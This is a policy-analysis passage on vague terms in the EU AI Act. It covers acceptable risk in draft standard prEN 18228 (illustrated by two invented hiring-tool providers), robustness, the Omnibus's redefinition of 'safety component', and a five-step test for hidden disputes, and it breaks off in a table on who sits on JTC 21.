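prEN 18228 defines acceptable risk as the level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", which is the wording of ISO/IEC Guide 51. A provider therefore cannot make a risk acceptable just by being willing to take it. But the definition doesn't explain how to find out what society accepts, or which society counts when a company sells the same system in 27 countries.

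The scope clause requires objective criteria but sets no acceptable levels. "Objective" can describe how people apply a criterion or how they chose it. If a provider decides that its tool may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants, two auditors with the same data should agree on whether the tool meets that limit, but choosing 2% over 4% is still a value judgement.

The headings in iTeh's sample show the order of the work:

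1. Management adopts a policy for establishing the criteria.
2. The provider sets criteria for residual risk, and updates them when necessary.
3. It sets separate criteria for the overall residual risk.
4. It estimates each risk, compares it with the criteria and takes precautions.
5. It evaluates what remains, first for individual risks and then for the whole system.
6. It reviews its risk management and, once the system is on the market, collects information and decides whether to act on it.

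The third step matters because small risks can add up. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects an extra 2% each of older applicants, disabled applicants and applicants writing in a second language. If the provider's limit is 3% for each group, the tool passes all three tests. But a disabled older applicant writing in a second language could face an extra 6%, and only a criterion for the overall risk would detect that.

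An annex covers the evidence for setting criteria. The draft defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". Data can show how many people a tool rejects or how many survey respondents object to it, but data alone cannot show how much unfairness an applicant should have to tolerate. Practitioners have noticed this gap. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, published on StandICT.eu, a website for standards experts, Prinzie asked for methods of defining acceptable residual risks to fundamental rights.

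The draft defines consultation as "seeking views before making a decision", so the provider has to listen but still makes the decision. According to the notes, consultation includes engaging with affected people and is useful when a provider defines its criteria. "Proxies" such as advocacy groups, ombudspersons and independent experts can represent those people. A provider could probably find a proxy whose views it expected to share.

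### Two providers, two limits

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, sell systems that screen job applications. In tests, each system wrongly rejects 160 of 2,000 qualified applicants under 50 (8%) and 220 of 2,000 qualified applicants aged 50 or over (11%). Both companies follow the same steps.

| Step | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The system should be at least as fair as human recruiters | Age should make almost no difference |
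| Consultation | Employers and a jobseekers' association | A trade union and a group for older workers |
| Evidence | A study in which recruiters' error rates differed by 5 percentage points | EU law against age discrimination, and an opinion survey |
| Limit | Qualified older applicants must pass at least 80% as often as younger ones | Error rates may differ by at most 1 percentage point |
| Result | 89 ÷ 92 = 97%, so the risk is acceptable | 11 − 8 = 3 points, so the risk is unacceptable |

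Alder borrowed its 80% from a rule of thumb that American regulators use to spot possible discrimination in hiring. The limit is much looser than it sounds because the 80% applies to the pass rate of younger applicants. If 92% of qualified younger applicants pass, only 73.6% of qualified older ones must pass (0.8 × 92), so the system may wrongly reject up to 26.4% of them. Birch's limit allows it to reject up to 9%. Among 100,000 qualified older applicants, Alder's limit therefore allows up to 26,400 wrongful rejections and Birch's allows up to 9,000.

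Both limits are measurable, and each company can connect its limit to the values of society. Alder points to what employers already do, and Birch points to what the law aims for. The definition does not rank these kinds of evidence. If the Commission cites the standard while it has this definition and no levels, both companies could claim the presumption of conformity with Article 9, even though their systems have very different limits.

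Birch's stricter limit also needs a bigger test. A system that treated both groups equally would exceed the 1-point limit by chance in about one test in eight with 2,000 people in each group, but almost never with 20,000. A "probabilistic threshold" should therefore specify the size of the test as well as the limit. Otherwise, a company could fail a fair system, or keep repeating a small test until an unfair system passes.

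A recent toolkit for recruitment systems gives detailed guidance but leaves providers to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to divide Articles 9 to 15 and an annex of the Act into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The toolkit includes a question about how providers define "acceptable residual risk". It suggests evidence, such as differences in results between demographic groups, and automatic alerts when a measure of fairness passes a threshold, but the provider has to choose that threshold.

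Punzi and colleagues also describe a problem Birch might face when it tries to reduce the difference. If its system runs on another company's closed model, Birch may not be able to find out what causes the bias. The Act reserves the fuller technical documentation for authorities, and companies that build on a model get only part of it.

### Why a standard might set no levels

JTC 21 is writing one standard for products as different as exam-grading software and lift controls, and no single error rate would suit them all. The Joint Research Centre accepts that standards need not prescribe measures for every system, and that it may be impossible to prescribe accuracy thresholds for each one. But it expects a standard to give providers explicit criteria and priorities for choosing metrics and thresholds, and to ensure that their choices are "demonstrably appropriate". A standard that met this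 expectation would probably have to specify which measure of unfairness Alder and Birch should use, even if it let them set the threshold.

Medical device manufacturers used this approach before AI companies did, for products that can kill people. The scope clause of ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk management standard known as ISO 14971, contains the same sentence, with "manufacturers" in place of "providers".

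The European history of ISO 14971 is less reassuring. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the Commission objected in 2010 that the standard let manufacturers consider costs when deciding whether a risk was low enough. ISO and the Commission then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce risks as far as possible, without taking economic considerations into account. The industry group for the bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew where to stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put the economic analysis in a separate document.

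This is a good argument for letting companies state their real reasons, since a rule against weighing costs may only lead them to hide that they do it. But the comparison with AI has limits. A patient who accepts the risk of a heart valve also gets its benefit, whereas the employer gets most of the benefit of a hiring tool and the rejected applicant bears the harm. Outside bodies also certify many medical devices, while the AI Act lets providers of hiring tools assess their own conformity.

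Supporters can also point out that the criteria are on record. The draft requires a risk management file, and an authority can compare the limit in that file with the test results. Because Article 9 requires thresholds to be set in advance, Alder should not be able to run the test first and then choose a limit its system meets. But a company that has tested early prototypes will already have a good idea of which limits it can meet.

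### Who should judge risks to rights

The main objection is that the provider is a poor choice of judge, because a strict limit costs it money and the harm from a loose one falls on other people. Competition makes this worse. If Birch spends a year reducing the difference between age groups and Alder does not, Alder can charge less, and employers may not notice that its system is less fair.

Galvagna (2023) explains why this does not fit the usual European method in *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute. EU institutions are supposed to make the political decisions and leave only technical ones to standards bodies. For instance, an EU law on boats sets maximum noise levels in decibels, leaving engineers to work out only how to meet them. The AI Act has no such figure for discrimination. Galvagna warned that these political questions would pass to the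 standards bodies, or to individual companies where no standard existed. Under prEN 18228, they would pass to companies even though a standard exists.

*The role of standards and standardisation processes*, by the digital rights network EDRi, asked legislators to settle the political elements of Article 9 in the law and to limit standards to technical matters and procedure. JTC 21 has more or less kept to that limit by describing a procedure and setting no levels. But legislators did not settle the political elements, so no public body has done so. This is a particular problem for fundamental rights because, as *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) emphasises, states have the primary duty to protect them.

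Defenders can reasonably reply that JTC 21 is not elected either, so a number from its experts would not be much more democratic than one from Birch. They can also point out that discrimination law still applies. A court could find Alder's system unlawful whatever its risk file contains, because the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act's requirements.

The second reply is weaker in practice than in theory. Applicants have to suspect discrimination before they go to court, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how the system treated everyone else. A market surveillance authority can see the file, but to challenge Alder's limit it has to argue about society's values, because the standard sets no level it could cite.

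Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that providers will make many of these judgements. They want regulators to give detailed guidance or take part in them, and they want affected people to have a meaningful say. Galvagna suggests that the Commission write "common specifications", which it can use in place of a harmonised standard, or that a public benchmarking institute take up the questions JTC 21 avoids.

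Who should define the term probably depends on the hazard. The provider of a lift controller knows most about how it might fail, and the people at risk broadly agree that it should not fail. For risks to equal treatment, a public body should at least set an outer limit. It could do this for each use listed in Annex III rather than for every product, and the Commission could start with recruitment, where the measurements are fairly simple.

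### The Commission's checklist

Before the European Commission cites a harmonised standard, the standard must pass a review against a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. According to ETSI's *Common checklist for ESOs*, the committee that writes a standard fills in part of the checklist as a self-assessment. Outside consultants often do the later review, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that its own staff would assess the AI standards.

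The table compares four of the criteria with the public parts of prEN 18228.

| The checklist asks for | How the draft compares |
|---|---|
| Clear text that leaves no room for arbitrary choices | Doubtful: nothing in the definition decides between Alder's limit and Birch's |
| Reproducible tests that show compliance in an objectively verifiable way | Partly: an assessor can verify that a system meets the provider's limit, but not that the limit is right |
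| Requirements on the product, not on the company's competence or resources | Mixed: the draft has clauses on management policy and staff competence, but Article 9 itself requires a management system |
| No interpretation or unsuitable repetition of legal requirements | Better: by setting no levels, the draft avoids deciding how much unequal treatment the law permits |

The first and last criteria conflict here. If JTC 21 set a maximum difference in error rates between age groups, it would leave less room for arbitrary choices, but it would come close to interpreting discrimination law. The committee cannot fully satisfy both criteria unless a public authority sets the maximum.

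The standard could still do better on the first criterion by requiring every provider of a hiring tool to report the difference in error rates between groups and the size of the test, and to justify its limit against a stated list of considerations. Alder could then no longer hide a large difference by reporting a ratio of pass rates instead, though it could still defend a looser limit than Birch's.

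The Commission used the same criteria in February 2025, when it reviewed all the draft AI standards. It found problems mainly with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fit together, and their structure and scope. The level of detail is the most relevant to acceptable risk, because a requirement can be too general to test. But the Commission did not list acceptable risk among the main problems, and the drafters changed prEN 18228 between that review and the enquiry in May 2026. The review therefore doesn't show that the Commission would reject the current text.

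The Commission's citation of EN 18286 in October 2026 does not show that it would accept a standard for Article 9 that leaves the provider to fill in a term. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which covers how a company organises itself, so a standard made up largely of procedures suits that article. Article 9 also requires a result, namely that the residual risk is acceptable.

JTC 21 can still change the draft. DIN, the German standards body, collected comments on it until 11 November 2026. At the same stage, the first draft of the quality management standard failed its enquiry vote and drew 1,288 comments, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

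If the finished standard fails the review, the Commission can refuse to cite it and reconsider whether to write common specifications. It told the Ombudsman it had no plans to write any at that stage, but might issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delays. Guidance would also be a quick way to set an outer limit for recruitment.

### State of the art

"State of the art" is also a general term in the law, and the provider has to work out what it requires at a given time. Both prEN 18228 and the Commission's standardisation request use accepted good practice as the test.

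In practice, "state of the art" often determines when a company may stop reducing risk. Assessors of medical devices treat state-of-the-art precautions as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced risks as far as possible, according to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who expected the same for AI and objected that the definition is vague "to the point of being circular". Standards are supposed to reflect the state of the art, but a company may point to a standard to show what the state of the art is. It is also unclear whether the term means the most careful practice that current technology allows or what most of the industry does.

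The difference matters to Alder and Birch. Suppose researchers publish a method that would cut the gap between age groups from 3 points to 1, and only one company has adopted it. The method is technically feasible, so Article 9(5) seems to require it if it suits the system. But it isn't yet generally accepted good practice, so a provider could argue that it isn't part of the state of the art. If every provider waits for the others to adopt the method, it may never become generally accepted.

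Even so, a provider has less freedom with this term than with acceptable risk. An authority can look at what competitors do, read the research and ask engineers whether a method is mature. Experts may disagree about borderline cases, but their disputes are about technology, and more experience with the method should eventually settle most of them.

### Robustness

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which roughly means that a system keeps working when conditions are not ideal. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that before a provider can say whether a system is robust, it has to decide which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). A technical report that the EU standards bodies adopted from ISO and IEC describes robustness as maintaining performance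 under any circumstances, which, taken literally, no product could achieve.

The answer to the first question depends on which mistakes matter most. A filter that selects videos for children should let through as few harmful ones as possible, even if it blocks many harmless ones. A shop may tolerate more false alarms from its detection system in order to catch most thieves. If conditions get worse, the video filter's provider should care most about whether harmful videos start to get through, and the shop system's provider about whether it starts to miss thieves.

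Tamponi and colleagues illustrate the second question by comparing two studies of medical image recognition. In one, researchers altered images of tissue samples to mislead a system that detects kidney cancer, using six kinds of attack at three strengths each. In the other, researchers trained a system to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, then tested it on American X-rays to see whether it still worked for a different population. Both systems used the same general type of neural network, and each team measured how well its system separated positive from negative cases before and after the change.

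Two teams could each report a robustness test for a hospital's AI system, one checking whether it resists deliberate attacks and the other whether it still works for patients in another country. Passing one test would not show that the system could pass the other. A provider that is free to choose what "robustness" means could pick the test its system is likely to pass.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can solve this. They consider it hardly feasible to write what the Joint Research Centre wants, a small number of requirements that apply across sectors and are also clear enough for specific uses. They note that the Commission is more explicit in its standardisation request, where it asks for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them. In their view, the existing and planned robustness standards fall short of this request, partly because those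 standards deal almost entirely with neural networks.

Under one proposal, general standards would define shared terms and principles. Standards for particular fields, such as healthcare, would list likely disturbances, their causes and suitable countermeasures for different uses, data and types of model. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, benchmarks and sandboxes (supervised environments for trying out systems). Providers could propose new methods and describe what had worked for them, so the guidance could change faster than a standard.

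Tamponi and colleagues say this would better meet the checklist's demand for text without arbitrary choices. That seems right for the choice of test. If the healthcare standard listed a different population as a danger, a provider of X-ray software would have to explain why it had not tested on one. The repository would also make it easier to look up what counted as "state of the art", since an authority could see which methods the repository recommended on the day a product went on sale.

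The proposal is limited because providers' contributions would be only informative until the standards bodies updated their recommendations, and because companies have an incentive to propose tests that suit their own products. It also leaves the provider to decide how large a drop in performance is tolerable. If a tuberculosis system misses 5 cases in 100 in Shenzhen and 9 in 100 in the United States, a field-specific standard can require the provider to measure the difference, but the provider must still decide whether the 4 additional missed cases per 100 are an acceptable risk.

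## Clarifying or amending a definition already in force

The term "safety component" in the AI Act is part of the test for whether AI inside a product such as a lift, a toy or a medical device is high-risk. Two years after defining the term, legislators decided that companies could not tell from the definition which AI systems it covered, so they changed it in the Omnibus of July 2026. Seven weeks earlier, the Commission had published draft guidelines explaining the old wording.

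Guidelines and amendments are two of the tools for repairing a definition that is already law. The table compares them with the others.

| Tool | Who uses it | What it can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Commission | How companies and authorities read a term | Courts can disagree |
| Worked examples | Commission, usually in guidelines | How people treat one type of product | A product with slightly different facts may get a different answer |
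| Delegated act | Commission | Only what the Act lets it change | Cannot rewrite the definitions in Article 3 |
| Amendment | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Any wording in the Act | Slow, and reopens old disputes |
| Court ruling | Court of Justice of the EU | The authoritative meaning of the existing words | Needs a case, and leaves the wording as it is |

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission can use delegated acts to add uses to Annex III, amend or remove them under certain conditions, and change the conditions under which a listed use is not classified as high-risk. It can also adjust the compute threshold for general-purpose models. But it cannot narrow the definition of "safety component" on its own.

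The Omnibus took about eight months, from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to its entry into force on 27 July 2026. That is fast for EU legislation, and the institutions were working against an August deadline. A court ruling on "safety component" is probably years away, because the high-risk rules for products do not apply yet.

### The old definition and its two routes

AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, or is such a product itself, and if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, but the Commission considers the AI high-risk even then. Mondaq notes that some companies had hoped for the opposite reading.

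The original Article 3(14) defined a safety component as a component of a product or AI system that fulfils "a safety function for that product or AI system", or whose failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".

The Act did not define "safety function", so authorities could have judged a component by what it does in practice or by what its provider designed it to do. For example, a lane-assistance system may keep a tired driver out of oncoming traffic even if the manufacturer sells it as a comfort feature.

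In its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the European Commission used the provider's intended purpose to determine whether a system has a safety function. A system that detects people near an industrial robot and stops the machine to prevent injuries has a safety function. A system that predicts when a part will wear out also has one if the worn part could hurt somebody. Systems meant only for comfort, efficiency or convenience don't have a safety function.

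Under the failure test, an AI system can be a safety component even if its purpose is not safety. The Commission gives the example of an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The system is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a fault in the AI could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. An AI system that only schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would cause discomfort or higher bills at worst.

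The two examples are more useful together because both systems save energy at home, so the manufacturer of a third product can see that they are classified differently because of the consequences of failure. The examples also suggest a legitimate way to take a system outside the definition. If an engineer adds an independent shut-off that reliably prevents dangerous combustion, a fault in the optimiser may no longer endanger anyone.

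The Commission's draft also limits the failure test to dangers that are more than theoretical, and it excludes purely financial loss, reputational damage and inconvenience. Harm to mental health can count, for instance if psychological trauma significantly affects someone's ability to carry out ordinary activities. This could bring some talking toys into scope, though the draft's only example of AI in a toy is a harmless music recommender.

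### Who wanted a narrower definition

Parliament pressed for the change, although its members disagreed about how broad the high-risk category should be, as Table.Briefings' *AI omnibus* (2026) reported in February. Parliament's two lead negotiators were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. Their two main demands are in the European Parliament's *Co-Rapporteurs Package proposal* (2026), an internal paper of 11 March.

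They wanted to add a necessity test, so that a safety component would make a system high-risk only if the product needed it to comply with EU safety requirements. They also wanted to move every law in Section A of Annex I to Section B. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys and medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, they take effect mainly through each sector's own legislation.

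The negotiators argued that manufacturers would otherwise have to follow two overlapping sets of rules, which would raise costs, create legal uncertainty and put them at a competitive disadvantage without making anyone safer.

The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, would not accept the wholesale move. According to its *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the move would have largely exempted medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future". The Council also feared that rules would become inconsistent across sectors.

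The Council's presidency offered five concessions, including a revised definition of "safety component" that would "clearly reduce the number of AI systems" regulated as high-risk. It also asked governments what else they might concede, such as moving only the machinery law to Section B. The final deal included that move.

The new definition was therefore partly a bargaining chip. Recital 7 of the Omnibus justifies it on the grounds that the old wording was not clear enough for providers and risked making too many systems high-risk. A clearer definition is not necessarily narrower, so it is worth checking separately whether the new one is clearer and whether it makes fewer systems high-risk.

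### The new wording

The new Article 3(14), in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps both original tests word for word. It then ties the first test to purpose: a component has a safety function if it is intended to "prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property. Three new paragraphs in Article 6 complete the change:

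- **Article 6(1a):** AI systems used "solely" for non-safety aspects of user assistance, automation, convenience, service efficiency, performance optimisation or quality control are not safety components.
- **Article 6(1b):** Despite paragraph 1a, AI systems whose failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety" are safety components.
- **Article 6(1c):** If a product needs outside assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference that does not affect health or safety, its AI is not high-risk by this route.

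The legislators mostly wrote into law the interpretation of safety functions in the Commission's draft guidelines. Recital 7 also repeats the draft's point that an AI system does not have a safety function merely because it is inside a regulated product. The negotiators' March paper has a similar sentence, so the idea was circulating before the Commission published its guidelines.

The table applies the wording to four systems, assuming the manufacturer describes each one as a comfort or efficiency feature. "Yes" means the system is a safety component. The middle column shows which systems would also have passed Parliament's proposed necessity test.

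| AI system | Old definition, as the Commission read it | With the necessity test | New definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas-appliance optimiser that could cause carbon monoxide, explosion or fire | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Heating scheduler that could cause only discomfort or higher bills | No | No | No |
| Lane assistance that could steer a car into a collision | Yes | Probably not, unless vehicle law requires it | Yes |
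| Heating optimiser that could let pipes freeze and burst in an empty house | Yes, because of the property damage | Probably not | Unclear |

The gas-appliance optimiser stays in scope because paragraph 1b overrides the exclusion for performance optimisation. The necessity test would probably have excluded it, since an appliance that can burn gas safely without the optimiser does not need it to comply. Rejecting that test probably mattered more for safety than anything the legislators added to the definition.

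Lane assistance stays within the definition for the same reason, but the practical effect is smaller. Cars are in Section B, so manufacturers do not have to follow the AI Act's requirements on risk management or human oversight directly. They will have to meet equivalent requirements once legislators or the Commission write them into vehicle law.

The frozen pipes example shows what looks like a drafting mistake. Article 3(14) covers danger to property, but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. A manufacturer could argue that paragraph 1a excludes its optimiser and that paragraph 1b does not bring it back into scope. An authority could reply that a function that can flood a house is not "non-safety related", because the definition covers danger to property. Adding "of persons or property" to paragraph 1b would have avoided the question.

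Systems that protect people but are marketed for another purpose may also be harder to classify. For example, a manufacturer might sell a camera that warns drowsy drivers, but call it a "wellness" feature. The camera would have had a safety function on a practical reading of the old text, but probably does not under the new text. Its status as a safety component then depends on whether its failure endangers anyone. A car with a broken camera is no more dangerous than a car without one, unless the driver has come to rely on the warnings. The Commission's draft could support either answer, because it describes endangerment as an increase in hazard and includes cases where a system prevents a protective response.

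The new definition therefore removed few systems from scope, at least compared with the Commission's reading of the old one. Moving machinery to Section B affects many more products. A system that stops a robot when someone comes too close is still high-risk, but its manufacturer's duties will be set out in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has to add matching requirements to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

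The Omnibus made only two other changes to the list of definitions, defining small and medium-sized enterprises and slightly larger "small mid-caps" by reference to existing Commission recommendations. Both groups get some lighter duties. In Article 5, legislators narrowed the word "manipulation" in the new ban on non-consensual intimate images. Brightening an existing image, for example, does not count, because it neither exposes more of the person nor changes what the image shows them doing.

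### Guidelines overtaken by the amendment

The Act required the Commission to issue its guidelines by 2 February 2026. In January, a senior official said the Commission needed more time because the guidance had to provide legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the member states' ambassadors confirmed the compromise text of the Omnibus on 13 May. The draft guidelines appeared six days later, on 19 May.

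The Commission's draft included the Omnibus's new deadlines but quoted the old definition of "safety component". Parliament had not yet voted on the amendment, so the Commission could hardly present it as law, and waiting until July would have left companies without guidance for longer. But the Commission could have printed the agreed wording beside the old definition and marked the examples that might change.

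The final guidelines had still not been published on 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500. The draft is still correct on the gas appliance and the heating scheduler, because the failure test has not changed. It is out of date on machinery, which it treats as subject to the Act's full requirements, and it does not discuss the new paragraphs in Article 6. A manufacturer that uses the draft in the meantime should check each passage against the amended Act and record which version it relied on in case an authority asks.

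### Scope that depends on the provider's description

The safety-function test gives a provider a lot of control over whether its system is in scope, because the Act takes a system's intended purpose from the provider's own instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. If two companies sold the same camera, one to "prevent accidents" and the other to "improve the driving experience", only the first would clearly meet the test.

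Under the Commission's draft, a provider cannot rely on a sentence in its terms of service that excludes high-risk uses if its examples and marketing promote those uses. It has to describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all its materials. An authority can therefore compare the manual with what the sales team tells customers.

The failure test is the stronger safeguard because it relies on evidence about the system's architecture and the ways it can fail. But the provider usually does the failure analysis first, and may overlook or play down a dangerous fault. An authority that doubts a classification should ask for this analysis as well as the manual. For example, if a provider calls its gas-appliance optimiser an efficiency feature, the authority could ask what happens when a sensor sends the wrong reading, and whether anyone has tested that case.

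### The same phrase in other laws

"Safety component" was a term of product law long before the AI Act, and it appears in the full title of the EU's Lifts Directive. Under the Commission's draft, only the AI Act's definition matters for classifying AI, so a lift manufacturer cannot rely on its existing list of safety components. An AI system that times the doors may not be on that list, but the Commission gives it as an example of a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone.

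Machinery manufacturers will have to keep the two sets of terms separate even after the move to Section B. They will use the AI Act's definition to determine whether a system is high-risk and the Machinery Regulation to determine which requirements it must meet.

The scope of "safety component" also varies slightly within the AI Act. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, Annex III also uses the term for critical infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For this infrastructure, a recital excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, but the Commission does not extend the exclusion to products. An AI system that only detects hackers would therefore not be a safety component in a waterworks, but could be one in a lift if its failure endangered passengers.

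Drafters who borrow a familiar phrase should at least check what it means in the laws the same companies already follow. If they need a different meaning, they could use a new term, such as "safety-relevant AI component", so that readers don't assume they already know what it means.

### "AI system" and the missing definition of a model

These tests apply only if the product contains an "AI system". Article 3(1) defines this as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment, but the system need not adapt after deployment.

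Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents, and traced most regulators' definitions back to the OECD and to a widely used textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Sharing a source makes it easier for a company to follow the rules of several countries, but it also spreads the source's mistakes. Sun and colleagues find that the OECD's later changes made the ambiguities in its definition worse.

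The Commission has tried to clarify the term "AI system" without changing its definition. In February 2025 it published guidelines that exclude some simpler software, such as programs that only sort records by fixed rules. This is a sensible use of guidelines, because the EU keeps the wording it shares with other countries. Legislators also left the definition unchanged in the Omnibus.

Guidelines are less suited to settling what counts as an AI model. The AI Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" itself, even though it places different duties on the providers of models and of systems. Regulators elsewhere have also paid less attention to defining models than systems. Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of AI systems and similar terms, but only 43 of models.

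Two cases show why the boundary between a model and the service built on it matters. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because parts of the app had led the model to produce the material. In Italy, the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, then allowed it back after OpenAI told users more about how it used their data. Those changes affected the service, but the disputed data may still have shaped the model.

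Under the definitions Sun and colleagues propose, the parts of AlienChat that drew out the behaviour belong to the system, not the model. This would help identify who made the relevant change, though a court would still have to decide who was to blame.

It can also be hard to tell where one AI system ends and another begins. Suppose a recruitment service uses one program to extract facts from applications, a second to score them and a third to draft rejection letters. Its provider might claim that the first and third do only narrow procedural tasks, which the Act can exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission's draft would treat the programs as a single system if together they materially influence the decision about an applicant. According to Mondaq, the same principle covers AI agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose.

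The Commission could similarly publish a working definition of "AI model" in guidelines and test it on real disputes. If the definition worked well, legislators could copy it into the Act when they next amended the law. Until then, it would not be binding, and a company facing a fine could ask a court to adopt a different one.

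## Checking whether vague wording hides a dispute

Legislators left JTC 21 to explain what makes a risk acceptable, and JTC 21 has so far passed that task to each provider. Some critics think gaps like this persist because someone benefits from them.

The charge is that open wording moves a contested choice to a later stage, where fewer people make it and the public cannot see them do so. The delay, the smaller group and the secrecy all matter. A court that interprets a vague word decides late, but it hears both sides and publishes its reasons. Legislators may make a deal in a closed meeting, but voters can still punish them for it.

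The charge can also be about the wording's effect or the drafters' intent. Public documents are often enough to show that a choice escaped scrutiny. To show that the drafters intended this, a critic needs to know who proposed which words and why.

In the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) finds that standards bodies are "playing it safe" by keeping AI standards general so that they can avoid hard choices about values. This comes close to a claim about intent, but avoiding a choice is different from hiding it. An engineer may leave out a limit on unequal treatment because they think engineers shouldn't set one.

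### Innocent explanations

Wording may be vague because its drafters don't know enough to be precise. If so, people with opposed interests should be equally unsure, and the wording should become more precise as evidence comes in. This explains much of the vagueness in "systemic risk" but less of it in "acceptable risk", since the invented companies Alder and Birch disagreed despite having identical test results.

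Drafters may also lack time or expertise, and there is good evidence of this at JTC 21. James Davenport convenes the working group that covers data and bias. In his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, he asks for more input on managing datasets and marks the part on measuring bias "help welcomed". Someone trying to hide a dispute about bias would be unlikely to invite outsiders to send in papers. In November 2025, Commission officials told the committee that its delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

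The same newsletter reports that the risk management group set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks so that it could finish its main standard sooner. As a result, providers will probably get less guidance on which risks to look for, much as they might if the group had wanted to keep that information secret.

Finally, the vagueness may be an open compromise, in which both sides know they disagree and settle on a phrase they can each accept. The record should then show the rival versions and who gets to decide later. The published negotiating texts of Article 9 include the stricter wording that Parliament proposed, but they are much less clear about who decides.

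More than one of these explanations can be true of the same word, so it is easier to start with who was left to decide its meaning than with anyone's motives.

### A test in five steps

1. Name the contested element. Ask what two well-informed people could still disagree about if they had all the facts. If the answer is nothing, the term is only vague, and better drafting or more research should fix it.
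2. Find the document that settles it, which could be a statute, a standard, a contract or a company's internal file. If there isn't one, whoever applies the term is making the choice.
3. See who took part and what record is public. The Commission's own expert groups are a useful comparison. Under their rules, as the European Ombudsman described in a separate inquiry, agendas, minutes and participants' submissions should be in a public register.
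4. See who can review the result, and who can ask them to. A right of review helps little if the people affected cannot start one.
5. See whether users of the term must disclose their own reading of it. A company that has to publish its limit can expect arguments about it.

The Digital Services Act shows how much the last step can matter. It requires very large platforms to publish their assessments of systemic risk eventually. The Commission received the first such assessment from the social media platform X in September 2023 and later refused to consider releasing it. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* reports that the Ombudsman found maladministration, partly because the assessment was meant to become public anyway under the law. The duty to publish did not get the assessment released quickly, but it gave outsiders grounds to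 demand it.

The charge that a vague term hides a dispute is strongest when the contested element is settled in a document that few people wrote, that has no public record and little review, and that nobody has to disclose. Strength on one of these points can make up for weakness on another. For example, if a company must publish its limit for unfair rejections, critics can attack the limit without knowing what committee members said.

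The table applies the five steps to four terms.

| Step | Fundamental rights within systemic risk | Independence of evaluation | Acceptable risk | Safety component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested element | Whether every provider must treat risks to rights as systemic | How freely evaluators can investigate and publish | How much harm to other people a provider may accept | How much of the AI in products is high-risk |
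| Document that settles it | The Code in part, then each provider's assessment | Contracts between developers and evaluators | Each provider's risk management file | The Omnibus |
| Participants and record | Independent chairs, providers and other groups; drafts public | Developer and evaluator; main terms often public | JTC 21 for the definition, the provider for the level; minutes and files closed | Parliament and Council; positions and final text public, talks partly closed |
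| Review | AI Office and courts | AI Office, where the Code applies | Market surveillance authorities and courts | Court of Justice; legislators can amend |
| Disclosure by users | Mainly to the AI Office | Mainly to the AI Office, where the Code applies | To authorities, not the public | Partly, through the purpose stated in manuals and advertising |

"Acceptable risk" does worst, mainly because of the third and fifth steps. How badly it does on the third step depends on how open JTC 21 is, and critics and the Commission have disputed that since early 2025.

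### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory (2025), in *Bias baked in*, therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who said they took part, or whom others described as taking part. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found 143 people:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
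| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

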